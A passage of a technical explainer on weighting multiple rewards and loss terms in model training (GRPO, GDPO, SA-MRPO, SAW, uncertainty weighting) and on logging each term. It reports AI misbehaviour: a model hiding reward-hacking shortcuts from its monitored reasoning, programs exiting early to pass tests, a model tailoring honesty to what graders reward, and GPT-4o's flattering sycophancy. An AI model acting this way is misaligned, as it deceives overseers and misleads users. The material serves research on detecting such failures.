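With the plain reward, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then the model exceeded the limit far less often than the original model did. The researchers conclude that when one reward is much easier to maximize, the model tends to maximize it whatever the weights are.

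The canceling of weights may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because it doesn't happen in GDPO. A simpler explanation comes from the exchange rate between the two criteria. Compared with the original model, GRPO at equal weights lost 5.2 points of accuracy on AIME and gained 83.5 points of compliance with the limit. A weighted sum prefers that trade whenever the length weight is above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06. All four tested weights are well above this, so none of them should have brought the long answers back. The weights may have worked as intended, and the tested range may simply have been too high. (The calculation uses test results, and the exchange rate on the training problems could differ.)

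### Conditioned rewards

The conditioned reward changes which responses can earn anything. With a length weight of w, the totals are

| | Short | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1 + w | 1 |
| Wrong, plain | w | 0 |
| Correct, conditioned | 1 + w | 1 |
| Wrong, conditioned | 0 | 0 |

A short wrong answer no longer gets any reward, so a model can't make up for lost correctness by being brief. If every answer to a difficult problem is wrong, all the total rewards are zero, and training doesn't favor shorter answers to that problem. This probably explains why the share of long responses rose so much on AIME.

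The early drop in correctness became much smaller, and final accuracy improved. None of the eight combinations of method and weight matched the original model's 55.4% on AIME with the plain reward, but seven exceeded it with the conditioned reward. At a weight of 1, GDPO reached 57.7% with 12.3% of responses over the limit, while GRPO reached 53.3% with 29.2% over it.

Lowering the weight also had a more predictable effect, at least with GRPO, where the share of long responses rose steadily. With GDPO on AIME, nearly all the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75. Liu and colleagues didn't report repeated runs for these settings, so that jump could be partly chance.

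Conditioning works well when one criterion clearly comes first, as when a concise answer is of little use if it is wrong. Without such an order, conditioning may hide useful information. A wrong answer in the right format is still a step toward a model that produces the right format, but a format reward conditioned on correctness would give it no credit. The InstructGPT objective couldn't have used this form of conditioning because its pretraining term and its preference reward apply to different text.

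Some combinations of rewards need less care. In a programming experiment with GDPO, adding a third reward for code that runs without errors cut the share of faulty programs on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%. The average share of test cases passed stayed about the same, at 65.8% and 65.6%.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Some developers, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model, leave out the division in GRPO's third step, which can hide differences between totals. Trained without it, the smaller model in NVIDIA's tool-calling task averaged 29.3% on accuracy and 0% on format over five runs. Before training, it had produced the right format 4.7% of the time.

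Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the rewards' ranges suggest a more specific cause. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. When correctness varies within a group, it easily outweighs format, with or without the division. When every response in a group has the same correctness reward, format alone determines the advantage, and the division scales its small differences up to the size seen in other groups. Without the division, advantages in those groups are much smaller than in groups where correctness varies, so the format reward loses much of its influence.

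*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a failure caused by the same division. Agents received an additional reward for their own predictions. When the task reward varied little within a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnified the prediction reward, and training collapsed. Training didn't collapse in the same setup with methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, including one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, although that result comes from a single run. The paper recommends subtracting the mean without dividing, and reports that decoupling the rewards did worse.

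The two results are compatible, because in both the division enlarged a minor reward wherever the major one didn't vary. NVIDIA's minor reward represented something the developers wanted and would otherwise have neglected, whereas the agents' prediction reward displaced the task.

### Other tests of GDPO and its use

GDPO is available in common training libraries, and several teams have adopted it for specialized models. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses it to train a model that judges whether other AI agents behaved safely. The judge earns separate rewards for identifying the type of failure, the harm and the source of the risk, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The team preferred GDPO because judgments that are right about different things can get the same total under a plain sum. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO for a model that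 searches for information. Neither choice is strong evidence that GDPO works better.

Direct comparisons are mixed. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that training on either faithfulness to the prompt or visual preference made the other worse, while GDPO improved both and raised faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide based on experiments with one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) lists GDPO as an idea that failed after four runs and favors rewards that depend on correctness.

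Two papers that propose improvements to GDPO also compare it with GRPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling task with a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO beat GRPO by 1.3 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and lost by 0.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter one. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a stricter length reward, which began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. Average accuracy fell from 47.8% before training to 42.6% with GDPO and 33.2% with GRPO. The GRPO runs also had a format reward and a drift penalty, so the gap between the two methods is hard to interpret, but the drop below the original model is clearer. Both papers set out to prevent this kind of imbalance between rewards.

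A developer can also train on different rewards in successive stages instead of adding them all into one sum, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Super. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the first stage covers many tasks with checkable answers, the second covers software engineering, and the third uses human preferences. Software engineering has a separate stage because its tasks take much longer to run. The first stage still mixes its tasks because training on all of them together helps keep the model from getting worse at any one.

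### Lowering the weight of saturated rewards

GDPO gives every reward the same influence throughout training, apart from the fixed weights. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward near its maximum should count for less. Their method, SA-MRPO, measures how saturated each reward is:

s_k = (average reward − lowest possible reward) / (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward)

It then replaces GDPO's weight w_k with

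w_k × (1 − s_k)^γ

The exponent γ, unrelated to the InstructGPT weight, sets how strong the correction is. At γ = 0, the method is GDPO. Suppose the two rewards start with equal weights, and the length reward is at 95% of its maximum while the correctness reward is at 50%. Length then counts for about 56% as much as correctness at γ = 0.25, 18% at γ = 0.75 and 10% at γ = 1.

This can change whether training makes a response more or less likely. Suppose a short wrong answer has an advantage of 1 for length and −0.5 for correctness. GDPO makes this answer more likely. With SA-MRPO, the combined advantage turns negative once γ exceeds log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3, and training then makes the answer less likely.

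In the first set of experiments, on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME with the larger model, from 11.5% to 16.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The experiment with the stricter length reward had two or three runs per method. With γ = 0.75, accuracy averaged 49.9%, about two points above the original model, while the average response shrank from 2,212 tokens to 856. GDPO's responses were shorter, at 487 tokens, but less accurate.

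The rewards on problems from the training collection put these gains in perspective. Each trained model's figures are averages over three runs:

| | Correctness reward | Length reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.746 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 | 1.462 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 1.439 |

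With equal weights, the sums are almost identical. SA-MRPO mostly moved the model to a different balance, with more correctness and longer responses. Someone who cares more about correctness would prefer that balance, but they could also have given GDPO a lower length weight from the start. The comparison doesn't include that option, so it can't show how much the adaptation contributes.

Like group DRO, SA-MRPO can put weight where no progress is possible. If a model can solve only 30% of the problems however long it trains, correctness will still keep a high weight.

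Wang and colleagues tested a related case by setting the length reward to zero for a random share of responses, so the model could never reach the maximum. When this affected 10% of responses, no method lost more than 0.4 points of correctness. At 30%, GDPO lost 5.9 points and SA-MRPO lost 2.1 to 2.7. These results also come from single runs, but they show no sign that the method is especially fragile.

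### Lowering the weight of uninformative rewards

SAW, the method from He and colleagues, looks at how much a reward varies instead of how high it is. It computes the coefficient of variation over the batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and makes the weights proportional to it:

w_k = CV_k / (CV₁ + CV₂ + …)

The idea is that a reward with nearly the same value everywhere provides little training signal, and that GDPO would scale its remaining fluctuations up to full size. SAW can adjust either GRPO's rewards or GDPO's advantages, and it adds less than 3% to training time.

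For a reward that is either 0 or 1, with a success rate of p, SAW's coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). SA-MRPO with γ = 0.5 gives √(1 − p), so the two methods behave similarly when p is high. If one reward has a success rate of 95% and another has 50%, SAW gives the first 19% of the total weight and SA-MRPO gives it 24%. SAW puts more weight than SA-MRPO on rewards that the model rarely earns.

The coefficient depends on where a reward's scale starts. Coding success as 2 and failure as 1, instead of 1 and 0, leaves every advantage unchanged but, at a 50% success rate, lowers the coefficient from 1 to 1/3. He et al. acknowledge this sensitivity and shift any reward that can be zero or negative so that its scale starts just above zero.

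Adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO improved tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the model and method. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The researchers evaluated each trained model four times, which averages out randomness in the test but not in the training. All the experiments used two rewards and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

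In the mathematics comparison by Wang and colleagues, a version of SAW reached 47.4% accuracy with 855 tokens per response, and SA-MRPO reached 49.9% with 856. Each method had two or three runs, with a standard deviation of about two points, so either could be better.

### Which reward saturates first

Which criterion was easier to learn varied between experiments. In the mathematics experiments, format and length were easy and correctness was hard. In the tool-calling runs by He and colleagues, however, correctness leveled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had almost stopped improving.

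One likely reason is how often a group contains both good and bad responses. NVIDIA's smaller model began with the right format in 4.7% of its outputs. At that rate, only 18% of groups of four include at least one correctly formatted response, and the other groups provide no training signal for format. The correctness reward gives partial credit, so it varies within more groups from the start. In mathematics, the original models' responses were sometimes above the length limit and sometimes below it, so most groups of 16 contained both.

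*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes another method, DARA, which addresses this by giving more weight, up to a limit, to successes on rewards that vary in fewer groups. With GRPO, GDPO, SAW and DARA, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a mistake in the format also lowers the probability of sound reasoning in the same response. The paper's own method, MRTPO, directs each reward to the tokens most relevant to it.

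A reward can also stop improving well below its maximum, in which case SAW and SA-MRPO weight it differently. If almost every response scores about 0.4 out of 1, SAW gives the reward a low weight because the scores hardly vary, while SA-MRPO gives it a high weight because the scores are far below the maximum. The low weight is better if the model can't improve any further on that reward, and the high weight is better if the plateau is temporary.

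Lowering the weight of a saturated reward is riskier when the remaining failures are the ones that matter most. Suppose 99% of responses earn a safety reward. With γ = 1, SA-MRPO multiplies that reward's weight by 0.01. If unsafe responses become ten times as common, the multiplier rises only to 0.1. GDPO does more to preserve such a reward, but *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents for caregivers, objects that it still treats safety as one of five normalized rewards. A conditioned reward could instead make the other rewards depend on safety, so that a helpful but unsafe response earns nothing. Even then, training might favor a small risk of unsafe responses if the gain in other rewards is large enough, which is one reason some developers treat safety limits as constraints.

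## Why each term needs its own metric

A developer can lower the weight of a saturated reward only after noticing that it is saturated, and the total reward doesn't reveal this. A total can also hide a term that is getting worse. Suppose the objective is

L = common + 0.1 × rare

and training lowers the common loss from 0.5 to 0.2 while the rare loss rises from 2.0 to 3.0. The total falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If both losses are the usual negative logarithm, the typical probability that the model gives to the right answer has gone from 61% to 82% on common cases, and from 14% to 5% on rare ones.

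A very different model could have the same total. If its common loss is 0.45 and its rare loss is 0.5, the weighted sum is also 0.5, but the model typically gives the correct answer a probability above 60% in both kinds of case.

The optimizer is working correctly. The common loss fell by 0.3 and the rare loss rose by 1.0, so the total loss falls if the weight on the rare loss is below 0.3. Plotting each term separately shows the developer this trade-off while there is still time to change the weight.

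### When a term improves but its criterion doesn't

Plotting each term separately doesn't show whether the term matches the criterion it stands for. In programming tasks, for example, the criterion is a correct program, but the reward usually depends on passing a set of tests. A program can pass by exiting with a success code before any test has checked its output. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training environments that the researchers deliberately made vulnerable to this trick and two others. They logged both the model's reward and how often it used the tricks, because a program that exits early gets the same reward as one that works.

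Google came across a less obvious case by accident. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

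| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open talk of shortcuts in the reasoning (frequency of related terms) | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, the model took about four times as many silent shortcuts at the end as at the start, while the number it discussed openly fell by only about 10%. Most of the drop in wording would then come from the model using fewer such words per shortcut, although the measurements may not be comparable enough to calculate this exactly.

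The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, since the quoted comparison covers only how often the model mentioned them. The run was also small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

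Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it checked the solutions for them as well as the reasoning. A metric based only on the penalized text would have improved as the penalty fell. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A separate metric can also become less trustworthy during training. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog compared copies of a model saved at different points in training, checking whose preferences each copy followed when two authorities wanted different things. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. Its honesty in alignment tests also depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, so a good honesty score might show only that the model expected that test to reward honesty.

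### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after it passed the company's usual review. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the behavior fell short of what it expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a short statement that preceded the fuller account, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

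Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to check for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests.

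No test in the deployment process tracked sycophancy either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had research projects on related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions. It decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test had another weakness, which OpenAI doesn't spell out in its account. Its measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward came from, so good ratings were not independent evidence that the answers were good for users.

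OpenAI is more certain about what happened than about why. It reports as fact that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that training included the new reward, and that the review had no specific test for sycophancy. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

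Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two changes favor the flattering answer, one by 0.15 and the other by 0.10. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.05 or 0.10. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, although the primary reward and its weight have not changed.

This fits OpenAI's practice of testing many small adjustments independently and then combining them. But the account includes no reward weights and has no comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without the new reward, which would have shown how much of the change came from user feedback. The numbers in the example are invented, and not every change in the update was a reward.

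In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This might be a better reward, but it doesn't replace the missing test for sycophancy. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behavioral problems block a launch, even if the evidence is only imperfect measurements or testers' judgment, and even when the A/B results are good.

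Developers can only build tests for problems they have thought of. Cheng gives another example from Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. OpenAI had already identified the risk in its case, which makes the missing test harder to excuse.

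### How many tests a rare failure takes

Even a metric for the right criterion can miss rare failures if the number of tests is small. If a model fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that it passes all n tests is

(1 − p)^n

A model that fails 3% of the time passes 100 tests without a failure about 5% of the time. After 100 clean tests, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. In general, the limit is close to 3/n:

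| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

How well a test set measures a criterion depends on how many of its cases cover that criterion, not on its total size. In the running example, a random test set of 1,000 cases contains about 10 rare ones. Model B, which gets 90% of rare cases right, would get all 10 right about 35% of the time and look perfect on them.

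The Redwood injury classifier missed two injuries in a test on about 100,000 ordinary snippets. Only the 2,447 snippets with injuries count toward the miss rate, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.26% at 95% confidence, or about one injury in 390. The test was also unlikely to detect a moderate difference between the first and final versions of the classifier.

Detecting a change takes even more data than setting a limit. Suppose a new weight doubles the failure rate on rare cases from 1% to 2%. A developer needs about 2,300 rare cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If rare cases make up 1% of the data, getting that many takes about 230,000 random examples, so collecting rare cases on purpose is usually much less work.

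These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. A million tests in English say little about how often a model fails in Thai.

### Forecasting failures that tests haven't found

A test with no failures can still provide information about the risk of failure. If a model has a 0.06% chance of leaking a password on the worst of 1,000 prompts, it probably won't leak on any of them when each is tested once. But that probability, along with those for the next-worst prompts, gives some idea of how likely leaks would be on a larger set of prompts.

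Jones and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method in 2025. It gives each prompt a risk score, such as

score = −log(−log p)

where p is the probability of the bad behavior. The method takes the highest scores in the test set, usually the top 10, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share S of prompts that score above a given level τ:

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −3 and one in 1,000 above −2. Each tenfold increase then adds one point:

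| Share of prompts | Score | Probability of the bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3 | 0.0000002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

When a model receives 100,000 prompts, the chance that at least one exceeds the true 1-in-100,000 level is about 63%, so the forecast isn't an upper limit.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes when this method goes wrong. In nearly all practical settings, the method is biased toward predicting failures that are too severe, which is the safer direction. The dangerous exception is a separate kind of failure that is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast can be far too low.

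They built two small experiments around this exception. In one, a program had to find its way through a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. On average, the test set would contain 0.15 such layouts and the larger deployment set about three. At those rates, only the deployment set has a trap layout in about 82% of test and deployment pairs.

One training term penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the actual worst scores. Used alone, this term often made models more predictable by making many of their risk scores worse. In one example from the password experiment, the forecast for the worst prompt before training corresponded to a leak probability of 35%, when the true figure was 93%. After training, the forecast was much more accurate, at 97.8%, but the password was less safe because the true probability had risen to 98.3%.

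For the main results, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked every part of the gradient that would raise a risk score and added a second term to preserve the model's other abilities. On a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, this method reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60. Training directly against leaks reduced it by a factor of less than 20. Both methods made leaks extremely unlikely, but the forecasting method changed the model's behavior on ordinary conversations far less.

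In the grid experiment, the two methods improved the forecasts by similar factors, 14 and 15. Afterward, a simple correction to the forecasts raised the factors to 52 for the forecasting method and 26 for direct training.

These results don't show that a developer can forecast a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The training prompts already included the rare attacks, and the held-out tests used new passwords with the same general types of attack. The researchers also designed both mixtures of common and rare cases, and they say it is still an open question whether the method works on failures that arise naturally. For now, the forecast is most useful as a warning that clean tests may not stay clean at a larger scale, and a forecast that they will stay clean deserves less trust.

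### Worst-group accuracy depends on the groups

Worst-group accuracy can also show failures that the average hides, but only in groups that someone has defined. Suppose model B's 100 rare cases include 20 patients with an unusual form of the disease. B could be right on all 80 of the others and on only 10 of these 20. Its accuracy would still be 90% on rare cases overall, but only 50% on the unusual form.

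In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested how much such differences matter on the celebrity faces, where blond men are the rare group. They kept the same group names but changed the split between training and test data so that none of the blond men in the training images wore glasses and all of those in the test images did.

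| Method and data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, usual split | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO, usual split | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO, glasses split | 92.4% | 59.8% |

Worst-group accuracy fell by almost 30 points, but the average hardly moved. Blond men make up only about 1% of the data, so a 30-point drop in their accuracy lowers the average by about 0.3 points. The researchers' own method, which also trains on slightly altered versions of the model's internal representation of each image, reached 72.1% on the glasses split, a clear improvement but still 18 points below its result on the usual split.

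A group's metric also depends on whether its labels are correct. On the bird photographs, group DRO had a higher worst-group accuracy on a split designed to be harder (91.7%) than on the original (90.6%), because of a known error in the original data, which labels three species of land bird as water birds. With the labels corrected, worst-group accuracy on the original split was 94.1%, so the error had lowered the measured accuracy by 3.5 points.

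Defining ever smaller groups is only a partial solution, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of 10 groups, and each group has 50 test cases. Chance alone will bring the lowest measured accuracy down to about 83% or 84% on average. A developer who keeps subdividing the data will eventually find a group that looks bad, even if the model is equally accurate on every group. Choosing the groups before looking at the results helps, as does checking any surprising result on new data.

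### What to log for each term

A log of the total alone can't distinguish between these problems. For every term in the objective, it is worth recording:

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The weight and the unweighted value of the term | Whether a change in the curve comes from the model or from a new weight |
| The term's value on held-out data | Whether the model is only memorizing its training examples |
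| The gradient share in the shared layers | Whether the term affects training, which its loss share doesn't show |
| A metric for the criterion, from a different source than the term | Whether the criterion improves along with the formula |
| The number of failures and the number of tests | Whether a rate of 0% means 0 out of 30 or 0 out of 3,000 |
| The worst group and the most extreme individual results | Whether a good average hides a bad tail |
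| For a reward, the share of responses at the maximum and how often scores differ within a group | Whether the reward is saturated or provides no training signal |

An average reward can look excellent while the extremes change. In NVIDIA's mathematics runs, the maximum response length under GRPO began to rise late in training even though the length reward was nearly perfect.

A developer can read the value of each term at every step with almost no extra work. Metrics take more work, so a developer can measure them at regular checkpoints, including one before training starts. Without the starting value of 11.2%, Google's final figure of 36.4% would have been much harder to interpret.

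Some useful records cover the whole run. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracks how far the model drifts from the original, along with its use of known tricks. A developer who adds a new term can also train a smaller version without it, which is the most direct way to find out what the term does. Repeating the full run for a large model would usually be too expensive.

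### Whether choosing a checkpoint is another weighting

One could object that separate metrics only postpone the choice of weights. A developer with 20 checkpoints and five metrics still has to pick one checkpoint. Preferring B to A in the running example implies a λ above 0.029, even if nobody writes it down. Jo and colleagues chose when to stop training by the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which puts all the weight on one group. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test than to its testers' doubts.

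The objection is correct, but the choice is easier at this point. As with models A and B, the developer can now measure the exchange rate instead of guessing it, and can discard checkpoints that aren't on the Pareto front before weighing the rest.

Picking from 20 checkpoints optimizes a metric much less than thousands of training steps would, so the metric remains better, though imperfect, evidence about the criterion. Suppose every checkpoint fails 3% of the time, and the developer gives each one 100 fresh tests. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes all its tests is about 62%, and that checkpoint would look safer than the others by luck. The developer should therefore retest the chosen checkpoint on data that played no part in the choice.

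Ranking can also only select from the checkpoints that training produced. If all 20 checkpoints treat rare cases about as badly as model A, no ranking will produce model B, and the developer has to change the training itself.

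## Setting weights during training and resolving conflicting gradients

The most direct way to change the training is to try other weights. In a grid search, the developer trains one model for each candidate weight and compares the finished models by their metrics. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't move the minimum, so an objective with two terms has only one ratio to search, and testing nine values takes nine runs. Each further term multiplies the number of runs by nine, to 81 for three terms and 6,561 for five.

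The choice of weights can matter a lot. In *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) trained a network on street photographs to classify every pixel, for example as road or car, to separate individual objects, and to estimate depth. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions for the classification task and the average error in pixels for the other two.

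| Training | Classes (higher is better) | Objects (lower is better) | Depth (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| Equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| Best weights from a grid search | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

With equal weights, the shared network was 9 points worse on classes than a network trained only on classes, although it was better on the other two tasks. The grid search fixed this with weights of 0.89 for classes, 0.1 for depth and 0.01 for objects.

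Developers can also search for weights with less compute. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, found that the ranking of different weights is often the same for small and large models of one family, so a developer can search with a small model and reuse the result. They also propose using population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest, so that bad weights don't use up a full training run.

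### Changing the weights on a schedule

A developer who expects the terms to matter at different times can plan the change in advance, as DeepSeek did when it lowered its look-ahead weight from 0.3 to 0.1. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used a schedule in a defense against prompts that trick language models into harmful answers. They fine-tune a model with two terms:

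L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r

The rerouting term L_s measures how closely the model's internal activity on harmful text still resembles the original model's. It reaches zero when the two are at right angles. The retention term L_r measures how far the activity on harmless text has moved from the original. At step t of T, the weights are

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

Training therefore starts with a weight of α on rerouting and 0 on retention, and ends with both weights at α/2. This order makes sense because the model starts out identical to the original, so the retention loss is initially zero. The equal weights at the end don't guarantee equal influence, since the rerouting loss L_s can't exceed 1 while the retention loss L_r has no upper limit.

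Averaged over ten test conditions, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters complied with 38.1% of harmful requests without the defense and 3.8% with it. Its score on a conversation benchmark hardly changed, falling from 8.05 to 8.00. These figures compare models with and without the whole defense, so they don't show how much the schedule contributed.

### Dividing each term by its loss

Another option is to set each weight to one divided by the term's loss in an earlier run. This removes differences in units, because a change of units scales the current and earlier losses by the same factor.

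Bled and Pitié (2025), in *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems*, tried this on a network that repairs images. The four training tasks were to fill in missing blocks, double the resolution, rebuild a picture from 10% of its pixels, and remove noise. The scores are in decibels, and a gain of 1 decibel means about 21% less squared error.

| | Equal weights | Weight of 5 on noise removal | Divided by earlier loss |
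|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six reconstruction tasks | 31.86 | 31.12 | 31.39 |
| Average for noise removal | 31.54 | 32.24 | 32.25 |

Dividing by the earlier loss improved noise removal but made reconstruction worse on average. A hand-picked weight of 5 removed noise equally well. Bled and Pitié call the normalized version the strongest on reconstruction, but that is true only when the network takes 100 repair steps per image instead of the 50 used here. They report no result for equal weights at 100 steps.

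The averages don't show that one task improved while another got worse. Doubling the resolution had an earlier loss 2.5 times that of filling in blocks, so its weight was 2.5 times smaller. The score for doubling the resolution fell by 1.86 decibels, while the score for filling in blocks rose by 0.47. Rebuilding from 10% of the pixels had the largest loss and the smallest weight of the three, yet its score stayed the same, so the weights don't fully explain how the scores changed.

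Dividing each term by its loss from an earlier run gives fixed weights. If the developer divides by the current loss at every step instead, each term contributes ∇L/L, which is the gradient of log L. Training then minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so halving any loss lowers the objective by the same amount, whatever the size of that loss.

### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall and colleagues arrive at nearly the same objective from a different idea. Suppose the labels for each task contain random noise with variance σ², which is unknown and differs between tasks. A task with noisier labels should then count for less. If the noise follows a bell curve and L is the squared error, the negative log probability of the labels is, apart from a constant,

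L/(2σ²) + log σ

Training adjusts σ together with the model's parameters. A large σ lowers the first part, and log σ keeps it from growing forever. For a given L, the best σ is where the derivative is zero:

−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L

The weight 1/(2σ²) therefore settles at 1/(2L). For classification, Kendall and colleagues use an approximation, L/σ² + log σ, which gives σ² = 2L and again a weight of 1/(2L). Substituting the best σ into the first formula gives ½ + ½ log L, so this method also minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the losses.

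If the common cases have a loss of 0.1 and the rare cases a loss of 2.0, their weights settle at 5 and 0.25, so the rare cases get a twentieth of the weight of the common ones. Group DRO would instead move weight to the rare cases because their loss is higher.

A low weight makes sense if the labels for the rare cases are unreliable, but it does harm if the model hasn't learned those cases yet. Uncertainty weighting responds only to the size of the loss, so it treats both situations the same.

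*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) reports a case in which uncertainty weighting did harm, using photographs of faces. One term scored the predicted positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and others scored gender, smiling, glasses and pose. Uncertainty weighting raised the weight on positions relative to the classification terms. On the larger of two image sizes, it had a gender error rate of 38.1%, compared with 18.6% for equal weights, and a slightly higher position error. On the smaller images, the two methods performed about equally.

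The method worked better on the street photographs, perhaps because the tasks differed mainly in scale. On full-size photographs, the weights ended at 43 for classes, 1 for depth and 0.16 for objects. These numbers largely reflect the units of the losses. Kendall and colleagues suggest that uncertainty weighting beat their grid search because the grid was coarse and because the weights could change during training. The margin was small, at 0.6 points on classes, and their table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. They also note that usually no single weighting is best for every task.

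### GradNorm

GradNorm sets the weights by how fast each term is improving. It starts from the ratio of a term's current loss to its initial loss, and divides this by the average ratio over all the terms to get r_i. A term that has fallen less than the others has an r_i above 1. The method then aims for a gradient of size

G_i = Ḡ × r_i^α

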